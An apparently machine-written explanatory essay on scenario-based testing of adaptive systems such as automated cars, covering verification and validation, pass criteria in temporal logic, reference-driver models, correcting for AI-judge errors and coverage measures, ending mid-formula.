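# Testing adaptive systems with scenarios: verification, validation and the limits of what tests can establish

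## What scenario testing is, and why adaptive systems are hard to test

Scenario testing assesses a system by placing it in described situations and judging what it does. Engineers run the situations in a computer simulation, on a closed track or in ordinary use. Much of the published work concerns automated driving, where test driving alone is not enough. Ničković (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic*, calls exhaustive real-world testing costly, impractical and dangerous, and traces the scenario-based alternative to a research project named PEGASUS. In June 2026, a UN vehicle-standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, with a shared method for validating the vehicles (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) sent treaty members a draft regulation on approving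 such vehicles. The draft takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the members object.

A scenario describes a situation, how it unfolds, and the conditions the system has to meet in it. For example, a car is driving itself along a motorway at 100 km/h when a slower car, doing 85 km/h, moves from the next lane into the space 20 metres ahead. Engineers call this a cut-in. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), the international vocabulary for these tests, defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes, each a snapshot of the road and everyone on it, and says a test scenario may add success criteria. When every value is fixed, as in this example, the scenario is concrete and a simulator can run it. If the gap is instead a range, say 5 to 50 metres, the scenario is logical, and testers can draw as many concrete scenarios from it as they want.

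The car's operating domain, usually called the operational design domain in driving, is the set of conditions in which it has to work, such as particular roads, weather and speeds. The UN regulation on driver assistance, as published on EUR-Lex, describes an automated driving system as capable of managing all situations "reasonably expected" within that domain without further input from the driver. People have to judge whether a 5-metre cut-in in heavy rain is reasonably expected, because testing cannot determine it.

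Suppose the developer requires the car to avoid contact during cut-ins and never brake harder than 3 metres per second squared. Verification means checking that the car meets this requirement. If the car closes on the other at speed v, takes t seconds to react and then brakes at rate a, it needs a gap of at least vt + v²/2a, provided the other car holds its speed. Here v is 15 km/h, or 4.2 metres per second. With half a second to react and braking at the limit, the car needs 5 metres, so a cut-in at 20 metres leaves plenty of room. Validation means checking that the car does what people need on a real road, including whether the requirement was right in the first place. This requirement is doubtful because a car could meet it by closing to within half a metre of the other, which would frighten the people in both vehicles. The braking limit, which is there for comfort, also forbids hard braking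 in cut-ins where nothing else would help.

Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, call a system trustworthy if it behaves as expected despite design errors, hardware failures, misuse, attacks and unpredictable events. Trustworthiness in this sense is a property of a system that deserves reliance for a stated use. Trust is the attitude of the people who rely on the system, and it can be misplaced. Most passengers will trust a self-driving car after a month of uneventful commuting in which nobody happened to cut in closely, though they will have learned little about whether the car is trustworthy.

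### Four kinds of change

An adaptive system is one whose response to the same situation can change over time. This can happen in more than one way, and earlier test results remain more valid after some kinds of change than after others.

The mildest kind of adaptation is adjustment by fixed rules. Suppose the car leaves a longer gap for the rest of a trip after braking hard twice. It will then respond to the same cut-in differently than it did before, but the rule that causes the difference was already there when the car was tested. The earlier result is still true, but only for the setting the car was in, so testers have to run the cut-in with both settings and record which one each run used.

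Learning during use limits what a test can establish even more. *Creating a Foundation for Next-Generation Autonomous Systems* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2021) describes systems that adjust their own goals and planning, through methods ranging from trial and error over recent experience to "life-long learning" over their entire history. If the car tunes its braking from its own trips and comes to brake half a second later, because late braking never did any harm on those trips, the earlier test result no longer describes how it brakes. How much this matters depends on how far the behaviour has changed, which the old result cannot show. Two cars that were identical when they left the factory will also come to behave differently, so a test of one stops covering the other.

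An update by the developer also replaces the tested system, but at a known moment, and the developer can hold the new version back until it has passed its tests. Developers may not always do so, and Sifakis and Harel remark that changing critical software over the air departs from standard engineering practice. Sometimes there is no alternative to changing a system after deployment. When the OSIRIS-REx probe first sent back images of the asteroid Bennu, the surface was so rocky that the planned laser-based navigation for touchdown looked too risky, and an experimental method using camera images replaced it. Ono, Selva and colleagues (2026) recount this episode in *Planetary Exploration 3.0* and want future spacecraft to change their functions at every level through software updates. They accept that engineers can then no longer specify the craft's behaviour fully in advance and check it against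 the specification.

Even if developers fix a system's behaviour before release, the world around it keeps changing. If human drivers discover that automated cars always yield, they may start cutting in at 8 metres where they used to leave 20. The car would still handle a 20-metre cut-in as it did in the test, but a scenario set built around the old habits would no longer show how the car will fare. Unlike learning and updates, which make individual results out of date by changing the system itself, a change in the world leaves each result valid but undermines the generalisation people drew from all of them together.

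### The formal picture

Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems*, put this kind of reasoning into symbols. They treat a system S as a mapping from situations to behaviours, which may also depend on an internal state. The environment E is also a system, and S ⊗ E is the combination of the two. A goal γ is a condition that this combination either satisfies, written S ⊗ E ⊨ γ, or fails. An adaptation domain is a set of pairs (E, γ), each combining an environment with a goal for the system in it, so it is roughly an operating domain with the requirements attached. One pair might be a dry motorway where a vehicle cuts in 20 metres ahead, with the goal of avoiding contact, and another an icy motorway, with the goal of avoiding contact at a lower speed. S can adapt to the domain if it satisfies the goal in every pair.

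In this sense, a system can adapt to a domain without changing over time. A car with a single braking rule adapts to the domain if the rule works everywhere in it. A sequence of systems S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, each at least as good as the one before, represents change over time. Human developers or an optimisation algorithm can produce such a sequence. Gabor and colleagues call this self-adaptation only when the algorithm is inside the system's own boundary.

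Gabor and colleagues define a scenario as a record with four entries: the situation, the system's behaviour, whether it met the goal, and a score for how well it did. This differs from ISO's usage, in which a scenario exists before anyone runs it. They want the collection of records to grow alongside the system, an idea they call scenario coevolution.

*The scenario coevolution paradigm* (Gabor, Sedlmeier and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that the scheme rests on two simplifications. It assumes that one can always decide whether a goal holds, and it counts a change as adaptation only if the system loses no capability, while noting that other definitions allow a loss. Under this definition, a system can never fail a scenario it once passed, so an old pass never goes out of date. Real learning can take capabilities away. The car that learned to brake half a second later needs a gap of about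 7 metres where it used to need 5. It still passes with a gap of 20 metres, but at 6 metres, where it used to pass, it now hits the other car. The paper sensibly recommends keeping old scenarios and rerunning them on the newer system, although its definition, taken literally, would make this unnecessary. "At least as good as before" is better treated as a claim to test than as part of the definition.

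### Why not test everything, or prove it?

Describing the cut-in by ten quantities (the gap, both speeds, road friction, light, curvature and so on), with ten values for each, gives ten billion concrete scenarios. At ten seconds apiece, one simulator would need about 3,200 years. A thousand simulators would need a little over three years, and the tests would still cover only one other car and skip every gap between 20 metres and 25. Sifakis and Harel cite a catalogue of 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles, which gives 15,400 pairs before counting larger combinations. An adaptive system multiplies the count again, because its response also depends on its internal state, and in a learning system that state depends on everything that happened before.

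A proof would cover every gap at once. The braking formula is a small example, showing that at that closing speed the car avoids contact from any gap above 5 metres. But it assumes that the car has correctly detected the other vehicle and measured its distance, and both depend on a trained neural network. For such cases, Sifakis and Harel suggest "relative verification", in which engineers prove the conventional components correct on the assumption that the learned ones are. They regard this as the best a purist can hope for, and add that somebody would first have to define correctness for a learned component, presumably as a statement about probabilities. Better proof tools will not remove that difficulty, because without a definition there is no theorem to prove.

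Traffic as a whole is also hard to verify because it has no fixed number of participants. A claim about it covers an unlimited family of systems, one for each number of vehicles. Sifakis and Harel point out that many properties of such families are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine whether they hold for every member, even when each component is simple. Proving each vehicle safe by itself is not enough, since four cars that arrive together at a four-way stop and strictly obey the right-of-way rule will wait for each other forever. Harel and Marron judged in 2021 that the best verification methods worked only for single components or for greatly simplified models of the whole system.

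Sifakis and Harel therefore hold that simulation and testing remain "the only realistic approach for global validation", whether engineers programmed the parts or trained them. They reach this view by ruling out the alternatives, which does not show that simulation and testing are enough. In the earlier article with Marron, they concede that simulation, testing and formal verification, "alone or combined", cannot give complete assurance even for today's systems. They also criticise the popular idea that a low enough risk per simulated mile nearly guarantees safety. Some simulated miles test much less than others, and a million on an empty motorway would never test how a car responds when another vehicle cuts in. For ordinary software, testers can measure how much of the code their tests exercised. Sifakis and Harel see no clear equivalent for autonomous systems, largely because nobody has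 a complete list of requirements and possible scenarios to measure against.

They therefore also want protection during operation, in the form of a trusted monitor that watches the main system and hands control to a simpler, trusted fallback when something goes wrong. The monitor has to detect the problem in time. In the 20-metre cut-in, the fallback has about four seconds before it must brake, but at 6 metres it has three-quarters of a second. Engineers also have to validate the monitor and the fallback.

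### What an inference from tests assumes

Anyone who concludes that a system will behave correctly on the road because it passed its tests makes four assumptions, and each can fail while the other three hold.

Test scenarios must be representative, and ISO calls this crucial for evaluating performance. In the cut-in example, a set with gaps of 20 to 50 metres provides no evidence about how the system handles a gap of 8 metres. When developers find a hard case, they will naturally train a learning system on it, and after enough rounds the system may do well on the scenario set without driving much better in general. Gabor and colleagues therefore want the final test data to overlap as little as possible with the scenarios used during development.

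A scenario test's pass or fail verdicts must be right. In simulation, a program usually decides them by checking each run against a formal rule, and that rule can pass bad behaviour or fail good behaviour. For example, a "no contact" rule passes a car that brakes so sharply that the lorry behind swerves off the road, while a "stay in lane" rule fails a car that crosses a line to avoid a crash.

The test environment must match real conditions closely. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) states that test results have value as evidence in a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for its use, only if the tools used to produce them have also been validated. These tools include the scenario database, the dummy vehicles on the test track and the simulator's models of sensors, vehicles and people. Small errors in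 any of them can determine whether the system passes. If a simulated radar detects the other car immediately but the real radar takes half a second longer in heavy spray, every simulated pass at 6 metres would be a collision on the road.

Lastly, the system in use must be the one that testers examined. For a frozen system, this mostly means checking that the software version, sensors and calibration are the same. A car that learns is designed to change, so it stops meeting this condition on the first trip on which it learns anything. Gabor and colleagues propose to limit the drift by allowing less change at the customer's site than in development, and less again once the system is running, with a human stepping in before any drastic change. The test results then apply to the car on the road only as far as those limits keep its behaviour close to that of the car on the test track.

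## Stating the claim and the rule for passing or failing

A set of passed tests can support very different claims about a system. Developers should choose the claim before testing, because it determines what evidence to collect. Four claims are common, and each generalizes further beyond the test runs than the one before.

### Four claims

The weakest claim is that the system passed these scenarios. Suppose the car drove 1,000 concrete cut-ins and in every one met its pass criterion, the rule for deciding whether a run passes or fails. The claim requires a correct criterion, and a record of the software version, settings and test environment so that somebody else could repeat the runs. It implies nothing about how the car would handle any other cut-in.

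A developer can make a claim about new situations by stating that the system fails in at most a share ε of situations drawn from a stated distribution. With ε = 0.001, the system fails in at most one cut-in in a thousand. To support this claim, the developer must specify how often each kind of cut-in occurs, draw test runs at random from that distribution, and calculate how much confidence the passes justify. The claim also needs a unit, such as failures per cut-in or failures per hour. A 2022 EU regulation sets its target in accidents per hour, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). A car that meets two cut-ins an hour and fails in one of a thousand will fail about once every 500 hours.

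The distribution is usually the weak point. In *Scenario-based V&V Process*, Möhlmann and Gerwinn (2019) separately estimate the probability that the system meets its requirements in a random simulated run and the probability that a random real situation matches a scenario in the catalogue. If the catalogue matches 98% of real situations and the car fails in 0.1% of those, the developer can claim only that the car fails in at most 2.1% of real situations, since it might fail in every situation the catalogue lacks. Even that figure depends on how well the recorded data represent real traffic.

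A developer can go further and claim that the system never fails within a stated region, such as every gap from 7 to 50 metres on a dry road at a closing speed of 15 km/h. How often each gap occurs no longer matters, but the claim has to hold at every point, including the infinitely many between the tested ones. Supporting it takes a proof, which is rarely possible for a whole driving system, or a limit on how much the outcome can change between tested points. Regulators make such demands anyway. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the car to avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in. In the 2021 text on Lexploria, this applies only if, among other conditions, the other vehicle holds its lower speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

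For situations outside its specific rules, the same regulation requires the car to reduce risk at least as far as a competent and careful human driver could. This is the last of the four claims, and the global rules of June 2026 apply it to automated driving generally. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that these rules prescribe no fixed test procedures and leave manufacturers to support the claim with a safety case. A manufacturer therefore has to define the human driver, put that driver in the same situations as the car, and measure harm the same way for both. A proposed amendment to the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, favours no single approach but would have manufacturers explain theirs.

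Being as safe as a human doesn't imply never failing inside the region, or the reverse. A car could be safer than a careful driver overall and still crash at one particular gap inside the region, or it could never fail inside the region and do worse than a person everywhere else.

### From a requirement to a pass criterion

All four claims depend on a rule for deciding whether a run failed. "Keep a safe distance" is too vague for a program to check. Someone has to choose what to measure (say, the distance from the car's front bumper to the other car's rear), a threshold, a period, and whether the threshold must hold throughout the period or only at some point in it. The cut-in requirement in the previous section allowed the car to get within half a metre of the other car. Suppose the developer now adds a rule that it must always stay at least 2 metres away.

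Signal temporal logic is a formal language for writing such rules. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) credits Maler and Nickovic with introducing it in 2004, and Donzé and Maler with a later score, called robustness, for how strongly a run satisfies or violates a rule. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, write the 2-metre rule as

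□[0,T] (distance ≥ 2)

where the box means "at every moment from 0 to T". A diamond, ◇, would mean "at some moment". To get the robustness score, a program subtracts 2 from the distance at each moment and takes the smallest result. A positive score is a pass and a negative one a failure.

In this run, the other car cuts in 6.5 metres ahead. As before, the test car closes at 15 km/h, takes half a second to react and brakes at 3 metres per second squared until the speeds match.

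| Time (seconds) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (metres) | 6.5 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Distance minus 2 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The score is −0.5, so the run fails, even though the cars never touched. If the other car had cut in at 8 metres, every distance would have been 1.5 metres larger and the score would have been +1.

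The score can also help support a claim that the car never fails in a region. For this simple car, reducing the initial gap by one metre lowers the score by exactly one metre. A score of +3 at 10 metres therefore guarantees a pass at every gap down to 7 metres. When a neural network drives the car, engineers usually have no such limit on how fast the score can change, so a pass at 10 metres does not guarantee one at 9.

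A run can be scored by its worst moment or by the sum of its violations, and the choice can change which run comes out better. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) make this point about a clearance rule in *ScenicRules*, which turns 19 driving objectives into rules that score how badly a run violates each one. Suppose the rule requires 2 metres of clearance, and one car drops to 1.5 metres for a second while another stays at 1.8 metres for ten seconds. The first car is worse by its worst moment, at 0.5 metres short against 0.2. Adding up the shortfalls over half-second samples makes the second car worse, with a total of 4.0 against 1.0.

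Rules also conflict. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved into the next lane, nearly entering oncoming traffic, because a scooter rider had fallen in front of it. They rank the rules and give each a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. With three rules below it, "no collision" has a weight of 8, so breaking it counts for more than breaking the other three together. People still have to choose the ranking, though Chang and colleagues found that theirs agreed well with human judgments of recorded driving.

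The 2-metre rule has a more serious defect. If another driver cuts in 1.5 metres ahead, the car fails at once, before it could have done anything. Signal temporal logic can express a conditional rule instead, of the kind that *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) calls a reactive requirement. For example, whenever the distance falls below 2 metres, the car must restore it within three seconds:

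□ (distance < 2 → ◇[0,3] distance ≥ 2)

This excuses the car when another driver cuts in, but it also excuses a car that let the gap shrink by braking late. It doesn't settle how to judge a cut-in so close that nobody could have avoided contact. To separate these cases, testers need a standard for what a good driver could have prevented.

### Reference drivers

A reference-driver model is a simulated driver that serves as this standard. Testers run a scenario once with the system and once with the model in its place. If the model also crashes, they class the collision as unpreventable and do not count it as a failure of the system.

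Regulation 157 contains two such models, both of which can brake but not steer. Manufacturers can use them for cut-ins, for hard braking by the vehicle ahead, and for cases where the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes both. The "competent and careful" driver notices a cut-in when the other car strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 to start braking, and it brakes only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away. Its deceleration climbs to 7.6 metres per second squared over 0.6 seconds. The fuzzy safety model predicts where both cars are heading and brakes early and gently, or harder as the danger grows.

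These numbers determine which collisions count as failures. At a closing speed of 15 km/h, the competent and careful driver closes the gap by 4.8 metres before it brakes and another 2.3 metres while braking, so it avoids contact only if the gap is at least 7.1 metres when it notices the cut-in. Collisions from smaller gaps are unpreventable by this standard, so a tester using the model would excuse the car that learned to brake late for hitting a car that cut in 6 metres ahead.

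Olleja and colleagues checked the models against 38 near-crashes from a large American study of everyday driving. They removed each driver's evasive action and let the models respond instead. The competent and careful model reacted in 34 of the events, usually later than the driver had (by half a second at the median), and crashed in three. The fuzzy safety model never crashed, but it typically braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the driver, and once braked for a vehicle two lanes away. None of the drivers crashed, partly because the sample contains only near-crashes. Still, they avoided three collisions that would count as unpreventable under the regulation's competent and careful model.

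On real crashes, the two models disagree even more. Solin (2025), in *Assessing the crash avoidance potential of cut-in crashes*, replayed 13 crashes in which the other vehicle cut in ahead. The competent and careful model avoided 5 of the 13. The fuzzy safety model avoided 9 of 11, after Solin excluded two runs in which it had braked before the cut-in began. Thirteen crashes are too few to establish the size of the difference, but a manufacturer free to choose between these models could make its obligations much lighter or heavier. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) shows that reducing a recorded situation to a few parameters can also change how a model performs in it, which can affect the verdict.

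Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, built a reference driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that no human drives like this all the time, since everyone looks away occasionally. NIEON's response time depends on how quickly the danger develops, based on a fit to human data, and Waymo sets a faster response for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. NIEON can brake in a straight line or swerve to either side while braking. It has an advantage over any human because Waymo simulates all three manoeuvres and keeps the best outcome.

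The comparison is lenient in other respects. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain that NIEON starts each conflict with the Waymo car's speed and position. If the car approaches a junction too fast, so does its reference driver, and the comparison doesn't detect the mistake. In 16 conflicts reconstructed from fatal crashes, NIEON avoided 10 collisions and Waymo's system avoided 12. By NIEON's standard, the other six were unavoidable from the Waymo car's starting position. The comparison also excludes collisions that result from the evasive manoeuvre.

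To pass, Waymo's system must do at least as well as NIEON in both total collisions and serious-injury events. It must do so within each group of similar conflicts, across all conflicts with vehicles, and across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. The system may do worse in some scenarios if it does better in others in the same group, but good results with cars cannot make up for bad ones with cyclists. Waymo does not weight the scenarios by how often they occur on the road, and Kusano and colleagues say they are not trying to estimate a crash rate. Passing shows that the system responds well to a chosen set of emergencies. To claim that the system is as safe as a competent human in general, Waymo would also need evidence on how often the car gets into emergencies.

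### When nobody can write down the right answer

Collisions are easy to recognise, but other failures are harder to judge. Suppose an AI assistant has to plan a week of meals for someone with kidney disease. There are too many good and harmful plans to list in advance. In software testing, an oracle is a means of deciding whether an output is correct, and the lack of one is called the oracle problem. This problem is central to testing general-purpose AI agents, but it also arises in driving, for instance when testers have to decide whether a car waited too long to merge.

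When testers don't know the correct output, they can check how outputs change when inputs change. They call the expected pattern a metamorphic relation. If another vehicle cuts in 25 metres ahead instead of 20 and nothing else changes, the car being tested should not brake harder. If a traveller asks an assistant for all flights to Lisbon and then for direct flights only, every flight in the second list should also be in the first. Neither check requires knowing the ideal braking force or the full timetable. However, a relation can expose only inconsistency, so a car that never brakes passes the cut-in check. The relation can also be wrong. A tester who expects the same driving after adding fog to the camera images will penalise a car that sensibly slows down.

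For the remaining cases, someone has to judge the output. Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use a language model, which can mark thousands of runs overnight. The model's mistakes then affect the measured failure rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) observes that evaluations usually report the share of outputs an AI judge approved without any measure of uncertainty. The paper proposes having humans label a calibration sample that the judge has also marked, to estimate separately how often the judge is right about good outputs and about bad ones.

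### Correcting for a judge's errors

Suppose a system fails in 10 of 10,000 runs, and an AI judge catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of good runs. The judge flags 9 of the 10 failures and about 100 of the 9,990 good runs, 109 in all. A developer who counts every flag as a failure will report a failure rate of 1.09%, about eleven times the true 0.1%. The same judge would give a good estimate if failures were more common. With 2,000 failures, it would flag 1,880 runs, and the reported 18.8% would be close to the true 20%.

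If the judge's error rates are known, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) applies it to AI judges. In terms of failures, it reads:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

The corrected failure rate here is (0.0109 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01), or 0.1%. The paper warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is for a weak judge. This judge's denominator is large, at 0.89, but the correction is still sensitive to small errors in the false-flag rate because failures are so rare. If the false-flag rate is 0.9%, the same 109 flags imply a failure rate of 0.21%. If it is 1.1%, they imply a rate below zero. Measuring the false-flag rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 good runs checked by humans,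 nearly four times the number of runs in the whole test.

Checking all 109 flagged runs by hand takes much less work, and it removes the false alarms and leaves the 9 real failures. The failure that the judge missed is harder to find because it is among the 9,891 unflagged runs. If humans check a random 1,000 of those, they have about a 10% chance of finding it. If they find nothing, they can say with 95% confidence only that the judge missed no more than about 30 failures. The developer can then defend the claim that the failure rate in these runs is at most 0.4%, which is well below the 1.09% that the judge flagged but still above the true rate of 0.1%.

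Human checkers also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that calibrating a judge against human labels measures its agreement with the labellers, which is not the same as its accuracy. If the checkers wrongly fail 1% of the good runs in the unflagged sample, they will report about 10 false failures. That scales up to about 99 across all the unflagged runs, an error as large as the one the checking was meant to remove. Rechecking every reported failure would catch most of these mistakes. The paper shows how to correct statistically for a known rate of human error, provided that, for a given true answer, the humans' errors are independent of the judge's. That assumption is doubtful when a confident, well-written wrong answer can fool both.

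Developers can reuse a judge's calibration in the Rogan–Gladen correction if the judge's error rates stay the same from one system to the next. Updating the system can change those rates even if the judge stays the same. For example, if the new version of the meal planner stops recommending obviously dangerous foods but starts getting portion sizes wrong, a judge that caught 90% of the old failures may catch far fewer of the new ones. The corrected failure rate will then be too low.

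## Writing the scenario set and measuring what it leaves out

A developer who claims a low failure rate, or no failures within a region, relies on scenarios that somebody chose. Developers usually choose them in four steps, shown here for the cut-in.

| Step | Result for the cut-in |
|---|---|
| Describe the operating domain | Motorways, day or night, dry or wet, up to 110 km/h, no snow |
| Write the situation in words | A slower car in the next lane moves into the space ahead |
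| Give ranges (logical scenario) | Own speed 80–110 km/h; other car 60–105 km/h and always slower; gap 5–50 metres; road friction 0.4–0.9 |
| Fix every value (concrete scenario) | Own speed 100 km/h; other car 85 km/h; gap 20 metres; friction 0.8 |

The last three steps come from Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, who call the version in words a functional scenario. They separated the levels because experts looking for hazards want plain language, while a simulator needs numbers in a format it can read. PEGASUS, a German government-funded project, built a test method around logical scenarios. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026) explain in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* that the method describes the driving environment in six layers, from road geometry to weather, and explores each logical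 scenario in simulation, on proving grounds and on public roads.

### From the operating domain to a test

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) classifies operating conditions into scenery (lanes, junctions, signs), environmental conditions (weather, light, connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). It also separates the domain a car is designed for from the one where people will use it. According to the standard, no practical definition covers everything that happens in the domain of use. Testers therefore need scenarios at and beyond the boundary of the design domain, such as a vehicle cutting in just after rain becomes heavier than the design allows. The standard requires them to compare the finished scenario set with the domain definition.

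Engineers need an agreed vocabulary to describe the situation in words, so that they mean the same thing by "cuts in". They then turn the description into a logical scenario by replacing each term with parameters. "Cuts in" becomes a gap, two speeds and the time the other car takes to change lane. For an adaptive car, the current setting is also a parameter.

Menzel and colleagues allow conditions and correlations between parameters, and omitting these can distort the scenario set. Without the condition that the other car is slower, a random draw will include many cut-ins in which it pulls away. The car under test passes all of these, which inflates its pass rate. Similarly, if 5-metre gaps occur mostly in slow, dense traffic, drawing gap and speed independently will produce far too many 5-metre gaps at 110 km/h.

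Even a concrete scenario can leave details unspecified. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) separates scenarios that fix a list of attributes from those that fix the vehicles' whole trajectories. In the table, the values for the cut-in don't determine how sharply the other driver steers, or whether they brake afterwards. Two simulators that fill in these details differently will run different tests under the same name. For a complete test case, testers must also add the expected behaviour and the test environment.

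Two further ISO standards cover the surrounding process. Under ISO 34502 (ISO, 2022), which applies to motorway-type roads, testers look for risk factors, meaning conditions that make harm more likely or more severe, and build critical scenarios from them. The standard sorts these into problems of perception, traffic and vehicle control, and leaves out misuse and cybersecurity. ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025) covers how to rank scenarios, for example by frequency, criticality and complexity, and how to turn them into test cases. Its clauses on checking the executed tests mostly contain requirements, but the one on coverage contains only recommendations. Practitioners at several companies, interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), also reported no established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient.

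### Where scenarios come from

Engineers can work out scenarios from the hazards they foresee. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, do this for emergency swerves at a T-junction. They list hazardous events and the control actions that could lead to them, model how the car moves from hazard to recovery or crash, and generate scenarios for each of those transitions. This method can produce dangerous cases that have never happened, but it misses any that the analysts don't think of. The scenarios it covers also depend on where the analysis starts. ISO 34502 starts from the traffic, so that the same analysis can serve many vehicles, and leaves the weaknesses of a particular image classifier to other methods.

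Testers can take scenarios from crash records instead of imagining them. However, these records mostly document the mistakes of human drivers, and automated cars make different ones. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a standard on hazards that arise without any fault in the electronics, gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. Few human drivers have crashed that way. Crash records also omit encounters that ended without a collision, so they can't show how often a close cut-in leads to one.

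Recorded driving does include those encounters, and it shows how often each kind occurs. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes how engineers pick out the cut-ins and assign each to a logical scenario, or create a new one if none fits. Engineers can also learn how the parameters vary together and generate plausible new variations. *From Research to Practice* (2026) recommends this approach but notes that it cannot ensure completeness. Rare events are the main gap, because a situation that arises once in a million kilometres has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in 100,000 kilometres of recordings. Pooling data helps, and the European projects SUNRISE and SYNERGIES are linking separate scenario databases through a common interface, according to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving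 Systems*.

Generators can supply as many scenarios as testers want. Some follow hand-written rules and produce only what those rules permit. Others are world models, neural networks that learn from data to synthesise driving scenes. These can produce surprising combinations, but somebody then has to decide whether they could really happen. The practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* also raised doubts about realism. *WM-Cov* (2026) points out that most work on coverage still assumes a curated scenario set or an ordinary simulator.

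### Too many combinations

Whatever the source, testers have to choose which values to run. Ten factors with five values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations.

Pairwise testing reduces this number by requiring only that every pair of values appears together in at least one test. A list of tests with this property is a pairwise covering array. With three factors of two values each, there are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

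| Test | Road | Light | Vehicle cutting in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Car |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Lorry |
| 3 | Wet | Day | Lorry |
| 4 | Wet | Night | Car |

The saving grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors form 45 pairs. With five values per factor, each pair has 25 combinations of values, which makes 1,125 in all. A single test covers 45 of these combinations. Covering all of them takes at least 25 tests, because any two factors alone have 25 combinations, and common algorithms produce sets of 40 to 50.

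The tests can miss a failure that needs three particular values. If the car fails only when a lorry cuts in at night on a wet road, it passes all four tests in the table. Ten factors with five values each have 15,000 possible triples of values. One test contains 120 of them, so a set of 45 tests contains at most 5,400, or 36%. Testers can cover every triple instead, which takes at least 125 tests and usually a few hundred, but these can still miss a failure that needs four particular values.

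The evidence for stopping at two or three factors comes from ordinary software. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US standards institute NIST studied failure reports and found that one or two factors were enough to trigger most failures. It is unclear how well this carries over to a neural network that interprets camera images, where a failure might depend on the sun's angle, a wet road, the colour of a lorry and the sky behind it.

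Covering arrays also give no information about the values between those that testers chose. Menzel and colleagues objected in 2018 that systematic selection methods of this kind provide no way to determine meaningful coverage.

### Measuring coverage

The simplest measure divides each parameter's range into bins and reports the share of bins that contain a test. Nine cut-ins, one in each 5-metre bin between 5 and 50 metres, give 100% coverage of the gap parameter. A stricter measure counts combinations of values from different parameters. The 45 tests above cover all pairs but at most 36% of triples. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the developer states what was counted.

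Arab and colleagues report 100% coverage of hazards, unsafe control actions and the parameter space from 1,880 simulations. The parameter space consists of the car's speed, the time to collision and the road's friction at one T-junction. Full coverage means that they tried every part of this space, but evasive steering avoided only 81% of the collisions in it.

Bins work badly when the number of road users varies, since each extra vehicle adds parameters. Mühlenstädt and Bause instead represent a traffic scene as a graph. Each road user is a node, and the edges record who is following whom, who is alongside, and who is coming the other way. They then search each scene for 18 patterns they defined by hand, including cut-ins. They compare 17,000 scenes recorded in six American cities with 2,050 scenes from the widely used driving simulator CARLA, where a script varied the traffic.

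The simulated scenes were a poor substitute for the recorded ones. At intersections, the cut-out pattern, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane, appeared in 8.2% of recorded scenes and 0.3% of simulated ones. Plain car-following appeared in 31.8% of recorded scenes and 42.3% of simulated ones. Counting patterns alone would have missed other gaps, which appeared only within a pattern. For example, the simulator had few neighbouring vehicles travelling at 12 to 15 metres per second in scenes that otherwise matched. The 18 patterns also covered only 62% of the nodes in the two datasets, so many road users were in arrangements that the list doesn't describe.

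These measures count a common situation and a rare one equally. To bring in exposure, testers can compare the share of each kind of situation in the scenario set, sₖ, with its share in real driving, rₖ:

D = ½ Σ |sₖ − rₖ|

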